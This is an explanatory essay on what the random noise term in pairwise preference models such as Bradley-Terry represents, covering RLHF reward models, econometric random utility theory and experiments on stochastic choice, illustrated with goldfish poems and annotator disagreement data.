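# What the noise term in pairwise preference models means

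## The logistic choice model and its noise scale

A pairwise preference model is a statistical model that uses choices between two options to estimate a score for each option. Psychologists built the first ones to study how people tell sensations apart, economists adapted them to predict whether commuters would drive or take the bus, and AI developers now use them to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person called an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many such marks to train a neural network, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

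Annotators sometimes disagree, and the same annotator may answer differently on another day. Preference models allow for this by including a random term, so the option with the higher score wins only with some probability, which grows with the gap between the scores. The term's role in the formula is clearer than what it represents.

In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or one by GPT-4o. Suppose 100 annotators read them and 70 choose poem A. The other 30 may simply like poem B more and would choose it again tomorrow. Or poem A could be better by a standard that all 100 share, and the 30 read carelessly or clicked the wrong button. Or the 70% could be only a number used to fit the preference model's scores, and the model's random term corresponds to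 nothing in particular about the annotators. Developers fit the same formula in all three cases. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question.

### Where the formula came from

These models descend from the "law of comparative judgment", which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. He assumed that the impression a stimulus makes varies from one occasion to the next, so the weaker of two stimuli sometimes seems stronger. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula, in which each item has a positive strength p and A beats B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). The two poems' strengths would then be in the ratio 7 to 3.

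R. Duncan Luce derived the same kind of formula in 1959 from an axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If a third goldfish poem joins the first two, the odds of choosing A over B are still 7 to 3. Train (2009), in *Logit*, traces the steps that followed. Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with people who maximise utility. Marley showed that random errors with an extreme value distribution lead to the formula, and Daniel McFadden completed the argument in 1974 by showing the converse, that the formula implies errors of that kind. The formula is therefore older than the account of noise that now usually comes with it, and Bradley and Terry's strengths can be defined without an error term.

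McFadden used his choice model to predict how people would travel. He recalled in Access Magazine that the official forecast for BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco, was about 15% of work trips. His model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that his forecast was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because the model had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station. A model of this family can therefore predict shares very well even when it is partly wrong about the people choosing.

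### From random utility to the logistic curve

A random utility model adds an error to each score, and the annotator picks the option with the higher total. For the two poems:

U(A) = r(A) + s · e(A)

U(B) = r(B) + s · e(B)

Here r is the systematic part of the utility, the part that a reward model tries to learn. The errors e(A) and e(B) are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the noise scale s stretches or shrinks them. The annotator chooses A when U(A) is larger than U(B), which rearranges to

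e(B) − e(A) < (r(A) − r(B)) / s.

So far, the distribution of the errors has not mattered. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes. Errors with a Gumbel distribution give the logistic model. The Gumbel, or type-1 extreme value, distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that a standard Gumbel draw falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

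The rest takes two steps. Write d for the reward gap r(A) − r(B), and suppose first that e(A) has come out at some value t. Then A wins if e(B) lies below t + d/s, and the probability of that is exp(−e^(−(t + d/s))). The second step is to average this probability over all the values that t might have taken, weighting each by the Gumbel density e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)). With the substitution u = e^(−t) the average becomes an easy integral:

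∫ exp(−u · (1 + e^(−d/s))) du, from 0 to ∞, = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function σ, evaluated at d/s. Hence

P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s).

The logistic choice model is the Bradley-Terry model with strengths p = exp(r/s), where r is the reward and s is the noise scale. The logistic function σ reaches 0.7 at about 0.85, so a 70 to 30 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85 times the noise scale.

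The gap between the poems is small compared with the noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of a Gumbel error, which in the present notation is π²s²/6. With s = 1, the difference of two such errors has a standard deviation of about 1.81, nearly twice the gap. Normal errors with the same variance would give a similar choice probability at this gap, 71% instead of the logistic curve's 73%. The advantage of Gumbel errors is that the formula for this probability has no integral.

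We can also learn little about each option's own error from pairwise choices, because the errors affect a choice only through their difference. A model with a logistic error on poem A and no error on poem B would give exactly the same choice probabilities.

The algebra also doesn't settle what the errors represent. In *RLHF and IIA* (2023), they represent differences between people. A population has a base reward for every text, each individual adds a personal Gumbel-distributed amount to it, and the choice probability is the chance that a randomly drawn individual prefers A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead gives each annotator their own utility function and adds a Gumbel error to it, so differences between people are in the systematic part and the error must represent something else. Both papers use a logistic choice probability, but it describes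 a population in the first and a single annotator in the second. Econometricians have also used the error to represent many other things, including unobserved features of the options and mistakes of perception.

### The loss that trains a reward model

Developers rarely fit the model by hand to a table of votes. They train a neural network that reads a prompt x and an answer and returns a score, and for each comparison they compute

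loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of this loss. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the formulation is a binary logit, the standard regression model for yes-or-no outcomes. A binary logit gives "yes" the probability σ(z) and "no" the probability σ(−z), where z depends on the explanatory variables. If "yes" means that the annotator chose A, and z is r(A) − r(B), then the annotator chooses A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)) and B with probability σ(r(B) − r(A)). In both cases, σ is applied to the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Taking the negative logarithm of this probability and averaging gives the loss above.

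The Bradley-Terry reward model is written without the noise scale s because developers have set it to 1, usually without saying so. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from a more general one and explicitly lists a logistic scale of one among the assumptions.

The two poems show how the loss turns a split in the votes into a gap between scores. If the network gives both poems the same score, the average loss over the 100 votes is 0.693. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 at a gap of about 0.85, where the predicted share of votes for A equals the observed 70%. At a gap of 3 it has risen to 0.95, because the 30 votes for B now add a large loss. If all 100 annotators had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and only the limits of the network or the training run would stop it. The loss therefore has a minimum at a finite gap only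 when some votes go against the favourite, whatever their cause.

*ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that, for a fixed list of items, the scores have a unique best fit, up to an additive constant, if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected. This means that for any division of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In RLHF data, however, the paper notes that the items are typically unique prompt-response pairs, so the network has to apply what it learns from one item to similar ones. The model therefore infers a 70 to 30 split on one pair of poems from many similar pairs, possibly without anyone having counted votes on that pair.

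*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the Bradley-Terry model because it gives a simple loss, but says that the model does not capture every source of variation in preferences. Economists took a similar view of the logit long before. McFadden (1976) remarked in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that researchers could use or misuse the logit without a theory of choice.

### Why choices do not reveal the scale

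The choice probability depends on the reward gap and the noise scale only through their ratio. A few values make the consequence plain.

| Reward gap | Noise scale s | Gap divided by s | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 75% |

If 73% of annotators choose A, the score gap could be 1 with little noise or 10 with ten times as much noise. Collecting more votes does not help distinguish them, because doubling every score and doubling s leaves the choice probabilities for every pair unchanged. Econometricians describe this by saying that choices do not identify the scale.

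Pairwise choices do not identify the level of the scores either. Adding 5 to both poems' scores leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and the constant can differ for every prompt. In a small example from Rawat, the choice is whether to keep or replace an engine. The rewards recovered from the optimal policy are 0.76 too low when the engine has low mileage and 0.10 too high when it has high mileage, but the difference between keeping and replacing is correct in both states.

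Modellers therefore have to fix the scale by convention, most commonly by setting s to 1. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, which estimates how much weight language models give to different medical errors. They report only ratios, such as the weight on a missed illness relative to a false alarm, because rescaling doesn't change them. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead fixes the scale of the rewards, which are weighted sums of several features, by requiring the weights to add up to one. Suppose that a fit with s = 1 gives a weight of 3 to accuracy and 1 to brevity. Under the sum-to-one rule, the same fit has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a noise scale of 0.25, and its predictions are unchanged. The modeller can then estimate the noise scale from choices, provided that the comparisons vary enough across all the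 features, but the estimate measures noise relative to the fixed total weight.

Fixing s at 1 is harmless as long as one remembers that it is a convention. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire uses µ for the inverse of s. He warns that the scale exists even though the data cannot identify it, and that this matters most when somebody applies the model in a specific context. He also shows that as s grows without limit, each of two options gets half the choices regardless of their scores, and that as s shrinks to zero, the option with the higher score is always chosen. If one group of annotators is more careful than another and the analyst has fixed s at 1 for both, the careful group will appear to hold stronger preferences. Some kinds of additional data can separate noise from taste.

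The noise scale s can be known directly only in simulations, where the experimenter sets the true rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates artificial preference labels from a known reward function and varies s. If the simulated annotator labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling s while keeping the reward gap fixed lowers that to 75%. This is because doubling s takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. Likewise, the poems' 70 to 30 would become about 60 to 40. In a small grid world, the paper's method for repairing a faulty reward function handled a rise in s from 1.0 to 1.1 but did worse when s doubled.

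The word "correctly" has a clear sense there because one trajectory does have the higher reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) makes the same kind of count. Of the 300,000 labels it drew from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% differed from those a noiseless annotator would have given. A single pair has that rate of reversals when its reward gap is 0.68 times the noise scale, so the typical comparison in the simulation was rather close. Nobody has noiseless labels for human annotators, and calling a third of their answers wrong would assume the error reading from the start.

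### Four quantities that share a name

Writers use "temperature" or β for at least four different quantities, which are easy to confuse because their formulas look so alike.

| Quantity | Whose behaviour it concerns | Where it enters | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale s | Annotators | σ(reward gap / s) | Choices closer to a coin toss |
| Rationality coefficient | People whose goals a researcher infers | Probability proportional to exp(coefficient × reward) | Choices more consistent |
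| KL coefficient β | The chatbot in training | Reward − β × distance from the starting model | Chatbot stays closer to its starting model |
| Sampling temperature | The chatbot as it writes | Score of each possible next word / temperature | More varied text |

The rationality coefficient is a parameter of Boltzmann models of human behaviour, named after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same exponential form. With two options, the model reduces to σ(coefficient × gap), so the coefficient is 1/s, and a noise scale of 2 corresponds to a coefficient of one half. The name "rationality" can mislead, because disagreement between people can lower the coefficient even when nobody makes a mistake. If 70 people firmly prefer poem A and 30 firmly prefer poem B, for example, fitting a Boltzmann model with one reward for all of them gives a modest coefficient.

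A similar formula arises without any random error. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe a "perturbed utility" model, in which a decision maker chooses the probability of picking each option to maximise expected reward minus a penalty, which may represent a limited capacity to process information. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chosen probabilities are from a default, and the default is to pick either of two options with equal probability, the choice probabilities again follow a logistic curve. The weight on the penalty takes the place of s.

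The same mathematics reappears in the chatbot's training, where much of the confusion starts. In RLHF the developers maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the chatbot and its starting model. The solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The developers choose β to stop the chatbot from drifting into answers on which the reward model is unreliable, and nothing in this step describes annotators. Rawat's engine example shows how far β can be from the annotators' noise scale. The starting policy keeps a low-mileage engine 60% of the time, the reward gap in favour of keeping it is 1.5, and β is 0.5. The trained policy keeps the engine 96.8% of the time. Annotators with a noise scale of 1 would favour keeping it 82% of the time at the same reward gap.

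Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the chatbot to its probability under the starting model, and puts the difference between two such rewards into the logistic loss. β therefore multiplies that difference inside σ, just as 1/s would, and a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how noisy the annotators are. The noise scale s is still there, at its usual value of 1. With s written out, the multiplier would be β/s, and DPO would give the same result for any two settings with the same ratio. The size of the reward relative to β has further effects on what the chatbot learns.

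Sources also use β for different quantities. In Bierlaire's notes, β is the weight on a feature of an option. Yamin and colleagues use it for the scale of the Gumbel noise, and *The Missing Coefficients* uses it for the feature weights divided by the noise scale. Rawat uses β for model parameters and λ for the KL coefficient, but notes that most of the RLHF literature calls that coefficient β.

Chatbot users may have seen sampling temperature as a software setting. A language model computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment, divides the scores by the temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and draws from them. This matters for annotation only when the annotator is itself a language model that answers with the single letter A or B. Such a model chooses A with probability σ(score difference / temperature), so the sampling temperature is a noise scale that the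 operator can read from the settings. If A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, the model chooses A in about 70% of repeated runs at a temperature of 1, and practically every time at a temperature close to zero.

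## What econometricians have put in the error term

People have no temperature setting to look up, so an economist who adds an error term to a model of their choices has to state where the error comes from. An error is "structural" if it has a stated source in the modelled behaviour, such as a fact that the person knew and the economist did not, or a mistake in carrying out a decision. An error that only accounts for the gap between the formula and the data is not structural.

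What an economist can conclude from the estimates depends on the source of the error. Suppose a model scores A above B and a person chooses B. If the error is a slip, she would have been better off with A, but if it is a taste the economist could not see, she was right to choose B.

### Sources of error for one annotator

Reiss and Wolak (2004) built the framework in *Structural Econometric Modeling* for studies of auctions, regulation and market power. They trace the unobserved part of a model to unobserved heterogeneity, agent uncertainty, optimisation error and measurement error, all of which can arise when one annotator compares two answers.

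Suppose a user asks how to remove the left pedal of a bicycle. Answer A is curt and correctly advises turning the pedal clockwise, because left pedals have a reversed thread. Answer B is longer and friendlier but gives the wrong direction. The reward model scores A higher, but the recorded choice is B.

| Source of the error | What happened | What follows about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved heterogeneity | She values a friendly tone more than most people do | B is better by her standards |
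| Agent uncertainty | She did not know about the reversed thread and guessed | B seemed better on what she knew |
| Optimisation error | She knew about the thread but skimmed answer B | She would choose A on a careful reading |
| Measurement error | She chose A and the software stored B | A is better by her standards |

Heterogeneity and agent uncertainty differ in who lacks the information. With heterogeneity, the annotator knows her own taste but the analyst doesn't. An annotator facing agent uncertainty lacks a fact herself, though she may still have chosen sensibly.

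Charles Manski's 1977 list, which choice modellers still use, has four entries: unobserved attributes of the options, unobserved variation in tastes, measurement error together with imperfect information, and the use of proxy variables. All four concern what the analyst lacks, and none requires the chooser to make a mistake. Unobserved attributes matter a great deal in transport, where the analyst may know a bus's fare and travel time but not how crowded it was. They should matter less for a reward model, which reads the whole text of both answers, but proxies are a more serious problem there. A reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of thoroughness will score a padded answer too high, and when annotators reject that answer, their consistent choices look like noise.

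*Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review in Marketing Letters, treats heterogeneity between people as only one component of the unobserved variation. It also reviews evidence that the variance of the random part probably varies between people and over time for the same person, and that the random part probably depends on the systematic part. In annotation, this would mean, for example, more noise at the end of a shift than at the start, and more on long technical answers than on short ones. A model with a single noise scale averages over these differences.

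### One wavering person or many steady ones

Thurstone had in mind a single person whose impression of each stimulus fluctuates. In the interpretation McFadden made standard in economics, each person has fixed preferences and chooses consistently. The choices look random only to the analyst, who cannot observe everything that matters to the person.

Thurstone's and McFadden's readings lead to the same formula. In Thurstone's, an annotator draws new errors every day, and P(A over B) is the share of days on which e(B) − e(A) is smaller than the reward gap divided by s. In McFadden's, each annotator keeps one pair of errors for life, and P(A over B) is the share of annotators for whom this inequality holds. The two shares are equal if the errors have the same distribution over days as over people. With Gumbel errors and a reward gap of 0.85 times the noise scale, P(A over B) is 0.70, which can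 mean that one annotator chooses poem A on 70 days out of 100 or that 70 annotators out of 100 choose it every time.

McFadden called the two models "formally equivalent" provided the experimenter offers each person a single choice. He explained that an economist would like the second model because it agrees with the classical assumption that people are rational. The models' predictions differ when each person answers the same question twice. If 70% of answers favor one option, Thurstone's annotator gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while McFadden's annotators always repeat their answers.

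Authors can still switch between the readings without changing the equations. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, add a Gumbel error to a single decision maker's utility and attribute it to limited attention, mood and imperfect perception. They note in a footnote that the same model can describe a population, where the systematic part is the consensus and the error is the differences between individuals. They mention the link to reward learning in RLHF, and cite evidence that people make consistent risky choices about 75–85% of the time. On that evidence, differences between individuals cannot explain all of the error, because each person's own choices also vary.

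Some data are also incompatible with McFadden's reading. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer poem A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Anyone who ranks the three poems consistently can hold at most two of these preferences, so in a population of such people the three shares can add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 210%, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce them. Shares of 65% each would be possible. McFadden gives the general form of this test for any finite set of options. Shares from a Bradley-Terry model always pass, because a population with Gumbel errors can generate them.

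Another of his examples shows that the contents of the error can depend on the pair. When people choose between a bicycle and a pony, their feelings about animals and machines largely decide the choice. When they choose between two bicycles that differ in colour and trim, those feelings cancel out and small incidental influences decide it. Annotators could likewise split 60 to 40 between a refusal and a helpful answer because their values differ, and split in the same proportion between two nearly identical helpful answers by accident.

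### Three error models and what they predict

Experimental economists find that the same person, asked repeatedly about the same gambles, gives different answers, so they cannot attribute all of the error to differences between people. They have developed three main specifications for the error term.

Harless and Camerer used the tremble model in 1994. A person knows which option she prefers but picks the other one with a fixed probability ω:

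P(A over B) = 1 − ω if r(A) > r(B), and ω if r(A) < r(B).

The error rate is the same for a close call as for an obvious one. Label-flip errors in reward models follow the same principle.

Hey and Orme, also in 1994, added a normally distributed error to expected utility (EU), which is the average utility of a gamble's payoffs, weighted by their probabilities:

P(A over B) = Φ((EU(A) − EU(B)) / s).

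Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s is again the noise scale. This model predicts many reversals near indifference and few when the gap is large. The Bradley-Terry model belongs to the same family.

Loomes and Sugden proposed random preferences in 1995. A person has a whole set of utility functions, draws one of them for each choice and then applies it without error:

P(A over B) = probability of drawing a utility function u for which EU(A) > EU(B).

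Here the size of the gap has no direct effect. What matters is how many of her utility functions favour A.

The models' predictions differ most when one option dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount of money, and a better chance for some amount. Every utility function that increases with money then ranks that option higher, so random preferences predict no errors. Trembles predict the usual error rate. Additive errors predict a rate that depends on the gap in utility, so the choice should be close to a coin toss when the dominant option is only slightly better.

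Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, included such questions in an experiment with 80 students in Los Angeles. One question offered a choice between 17 tokens for certain and an equal chance of 17 or 18 tokens. The students answered it three times, with other questions in between, and only 6% changed their answer. On four questions where neither gamble was clearly better, between 39% and 51% changed theirs.

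A pure tremble model fits these figures poorly. If 45% of people change their answer at least once in three attempts, ω must be about 18%, and just as many people should have changed their answer on the dominated question. Additive errors with a single noise scale also fit poorly. The average payoffs of the two options differ by half a token in the dominated question and by 7.25 tokens in one of the harder questions, so a student who cared only about the average should have changed answers far more often on the dominated question. Risk aversion could make the options in the harder questions closer in value, but they would have to be very close for a large share of the students. Random preferences fit the data best, and adding a tremble of about 2% would account for the remaining 6%.

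Letting the noise vary from pair to pair can repair additive models. Buschena and Zilberman let its standard deviation differ between decision problems. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) describes a model by He and Natenzon in which the choice probability depends on the utility gap divided by a measure of how different the two gambles are. Small differences are then easy to detect when everything else is equal. Reward models face a version of the same problem. If two answers are identical except for one wrong digit, nearly every annotator will choose the correct one. A model with s fixed at 1 can reproduce this only by putting a large gap between their scores, however little the digit matters.

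### When greater caution predicts more gambling

If a parameter measures risk aversion, raising it should lower the predicted chance of choosing the risky option. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that the standard models with additive errors can sharply violate this property.

Suppose someone chooses between 5 dollars for certain and a coin toss that pays 2 or 12 dollars. Her utility for x dollars is x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or the logarithm of x when ρ = 1. This is a common formula in which a higher ρ means more aversion to risk. Her choice is logistic with a noise scale of 0.05. The "certainty equivalent" is the sure amount she values exactly as much as the coin toss.

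| Risk aversion ρ | Certainty equivalent of the coin toss | Predicted chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.00 | 100% |
| 1 | $4.90 | 40% |
| 1.5 | $4.03 | 12% |
| 3 | $2.79 | 29% |
| 5 | $2.38 | 46% |

The coin toss becomes less attractive to her as ρ rises down the table, yet beyond a ρ of roughly 1.6 the model predicts that she will choose it more often as ρ rises further. A high ρ flattens the utility curve at these amounts, so the difference in utility between the two options shrinks towards zero while the noise stays the same size. Her predicted probability of choosing the coin toss therefore rises towards one half.

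This makes ρ hard to estimate from choices. In the example, a share of 29% fits both a ρ of 3 and a ρ of about 1.07, which describes a much less cautious person. Apesteguia and Ballester warn of identification problems and biased estimates. They propose putting the randomness into ρ itself, as in a random preference model. The person draws a ρ for each choice and takes the coin toss whenever the draw is below about 0.95, the value at which she is indifferent. Shifting all her draws upwards can then only make the coin toss less likely.

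A reward that is a weighted sum of features avoids this defect, at least while the noise scale and the other weights stay fixed. Putting more weight on brevity then always raises the predicted chance that the shorter answer wins. The defect appears when a parameter changes the units of utility but not the scale of the noise.

### Randomness as a choice

In another group of theories, the randomness results from what the person is trying to achieve, rather than from something that happens to the person or the analyst.

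Models of rational inattention start from the cost of paying attention. An annotator could study two long answers until she was sure which was better, but this takes effort, and she stops when further certainty is not worth it. If the cost is proportional to the information she takes in, measured as the expected reduction in her uncertainty, the best she can do is to choose A with probability

P(A over B) = q · exp(r(A)/s) / (q · exp(r(A)/s) + (1 − q) · exp(r(B)/s)).

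Here s is the cost of a unit of information, and q is the overall probability of choosing A before she looks at this pair. When q is one half, the formula is the logistic curve. If she has learned that the answer on the left is usually better, and q is 0.6 for that side, a gap that would give the left answer a 70% chance at q of one half gives it 78%. The perturbed utility models that Zeng and colleagues describe have the same form, but with a more general cost as the penalty.

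On this account, she sometimes chooses the worse answer, but she hasn't misjudged how hard to try. Unlike a fixed noise scale, the account also implies that if a correct choice becomes twice as valuable to her and attention takes the same effort as before, the gap doubles relative to s and her choices become more consistent.

With deliberate randomisation, the person wants her choice to be random. Mark Machina suggested in 1985 that someone might strictly prefer a random choice between two gambles to either gamble alone. Agranov and Ortoleva illustrate the idea with a model of a cautious person who is unsure which of several utility functions is right for her. She values each gamble by the lowest certainty equivalent that any of these functions gives it. If one gamble is bad under the first function and the other is bad under the second, a mixture may be tolerable under both.

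Their experiment tested this by asking students some questions three times in a row, after telling them that each question would come three times. Moods and perceptions have little time to change between consecutive repetitions, so they reasoned that random utility and bounded rationality should both predict the same answer each time. But 71% of the students gave different answers at least once, compared with 90% when the repetitions were far apart. In the part with distant repetitions, students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin decide. 29% did so at least once, which an expected utility maximiser would never do. Most students who gave a classifiable reason for varying their consecutive answers said they did it deliberately, and they often mentioned hedging or diversification.

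Agranov and Ortoleva sorted the students by their behaviour in both parts and found that 61% fitted only deliberate randomisation, 23% fitted random utility or bounded rationality, and 6% never varied. They stress that the test depends on the assumption that a person's utility can't receive a fresh shock between two consecutive questions that she knows to be identical. If it can, ordinary random utility explains the same answers.

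Later experiments leave less room for deliberate randomisation. Agranov and Ortoleva had concluded that the difference in expected utility explained little once they took account of whether a question was "hard" or "easy". *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) found a flaw in their design. The hard questions all had much smaller utility differences than the easy ones, with nothing in between, so the labels already captured most of the effect. Its new experiment used 20 pairs of gambles to estimate each person's utility function and 37 other pairs to test it, 30 of them with intermediate differences. People were less consistent the closer they were to indifference, as an additive error model predicts.

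The same participants could also choose a randomising device openly, and they used it more often near indifference. However, the mixtures they chose did not match the proportions in which their repeated answers varied, as they should have if that variation were deliberate randomisation. In a further experiment, a costly coin flip attracted only 4.5% of choices, and 165 of 221 participants never chose it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when offered the option, but deny that this is needed to explain ordinary inconsistency.

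Adeney reached a similar result with a different method. He let 900 online participants mix two gambles in any proportion, and later offered them a choice between one of the gambles and the mixture they had made. Someone who preferred the mixture should put all the weight on it. Someone whose mixture was 70% gamble A because she leaned towards A, with some noise, should lean towards A again. Fewer than 15% of the observations fitted a real preference for mixtures, and about 75% fitted noisy choice. The noisy pattern is easier to satisfy by luck, since it only requires the weights to lean the right way, but Adeney also compared both rates with those of a person choosing weights at random. The noisy pattern was more common than random choice would produce, and the pattern expected from a preference for mixtures was less common.

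How often people randomise depends heavily on the price of not doing so. *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) charged subjects a small fee to pick a particular option but nothing to randomise, and a majority knowingly randomised. Anyone close enough to indifference would do so to save the fee, so the result is better evidence that people know when they are nearly indifferent than that they like randomising for its own sake. An annotator who labels a pair once for a flat fee has no gamble to hedge, so deliberate randomisation probably adds little to her noise. But if she is forced to choose between two answers that seem equally good, she may well knowingly pick one at random.

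### Whether the error counts as welfare

Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, review three interpretations of a person who chooses differently on different occasions: her preferences change, she makes mistakes, or she wants to randomise. They note that conclusions about welfare vary greatly depending on the interpretation. This is because a measure of welfare should include the error if it is part of utility but not if it is a mistake.

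The two goldfish poems show how much this matters. If poem A has a reward of 0.85, poem B has a reward of 0, and the noise scale is 1, then 70% choose A. A publisher can send everyone poem A or let each reader choose. Sending everyone A yields an average reward of 0.85.

Suppose first that the errors are real tastes. The readers who choose B do so because they enjoy it more, and free choice gives an average utility of

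s · ln(exp(r(A)/s) + exp(r(B)/s)) = ln(exp(0.85) + 1) ≈ 1.21,

leaving out a constant that is the same under both policies. Letting people choose is therefore worth 0.36 more than sending everyone A. Transport economists use this "log-sum" formula to value a new bus line or road, and it counts every traveller's error as a benefit that the traveller really receives.

If the errors are mistakes instead, the 30% who choose B get the worse poem. The average under free choice falls to 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.60, which is 0.25 less than sending everyone A. Whether to offer a choice or send everyone A therefore depends on what the errors represent, even though the votes and fitted scores are the same in both cases.

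Other sources of error need other remedies. If readers choose B because they lack a fact, as with the bicycle pedal, it may be better to tell them the fact than to choose for them. If the software recorded the wrong poem, the readers got what they wanted and only the estimate of r needs correcting. Adeney concludes that, because most mixtures in his data reflect noise around a stable preference, giving people the option they choose most often is likely to serve them better than giving them a mixture in the proportions of their choices. The minority who really do prefer a mixture would not get what they chose under that policy.

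## The case that the noise is real disagreement

People who read the noise as real disagreement say that annotators want different things from a chatbot, and that each may be sure of her own preferences. The reward model has no input for who is judging, so differences between annotators look random. McFadden's population reading interprets the noise in commuters' choices the same way.

According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), critics in language research had already argued that annotators can disagree because a text is ambiguous, because they interpret it differently or because their values differ. In reward models, these critics object to the assumption of a single reward function. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard formula implicitly assumes that all annotators share the same preferences. Ignoring their differences can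 bias the estimated rewards.

### Two groups that look like one noisy annotator

Suppose answer A is detailed and answer B is brief. Half the annotators like detail and have a reward gap (A minus B) of +4. The other half like brevity and have a gap of −2. Everyone's noise scale is 1.

| Who chooses | Reward gap | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who like detail | +4 | 98.2% |
| Annotators who like brevity | −2 | 11.9% |
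| Both halves pooled | +1 on average | 55.1% |
| A single group that shares the average gap | +1 | 73.1% |

A model with one reward function has to fit the 55.1% with one gap. That gap is ln(0.551/0.449), or about 0.2, a fifth of the true average. An analyst who knew that the average gap was 1 and assumed that everybody shared it would infer a noise scale of 4.9. The analyst would be mistaking disagreement for a fivefold rise in noise, although every annotator is as careful as before.

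Pooled votes don't recover the average gap because the logistic curve flattens out. Annotators with a gap of +4 already choose A 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their votes. If their gap were +40, the average gap would be 19, but the pooled share would only rise from 55% to 56%. With groups of unequal size, the response with the higher average can even lose the vote. If 40% of annotators have the gap of +4 and 60% have the gap of −2, A is ahead by 0.4 on average but gets only 46% of the votes.

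One common fix, which the statistical review describes, gives each annotator a separate rationality coefficient. Some annotators can be noisier than others, but they all share one reward function. If that function favours A, any positive coefficient puts the chance of choosing A above one half. The annotators who like brevity choose A 12% of the time, so no positive coefficient fits them.

With only two answers, the pooled votes look exactly like those of one noisy population. A third answer can reveal the mixture. Suppose each group's gap between B and C is the same as its gap between A and B. Then 55.1% also choose B over C. In a Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply along the chain, so about 60% should choose A over C, but in the mixture only 50.9% do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley-Terry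 model cannot represent a mixture of such models. However, odds that fail to multiply don't prove that people disagree, because label-flip errors would have the same effect.

### What annotators disagree about

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Most public preference datasets had included only one vote per pair or a single merged label. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual votes for two of these datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, who could also declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5.

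The researchers called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
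|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
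| Errors | False, broken or mistaken answers | 14% | 24% |

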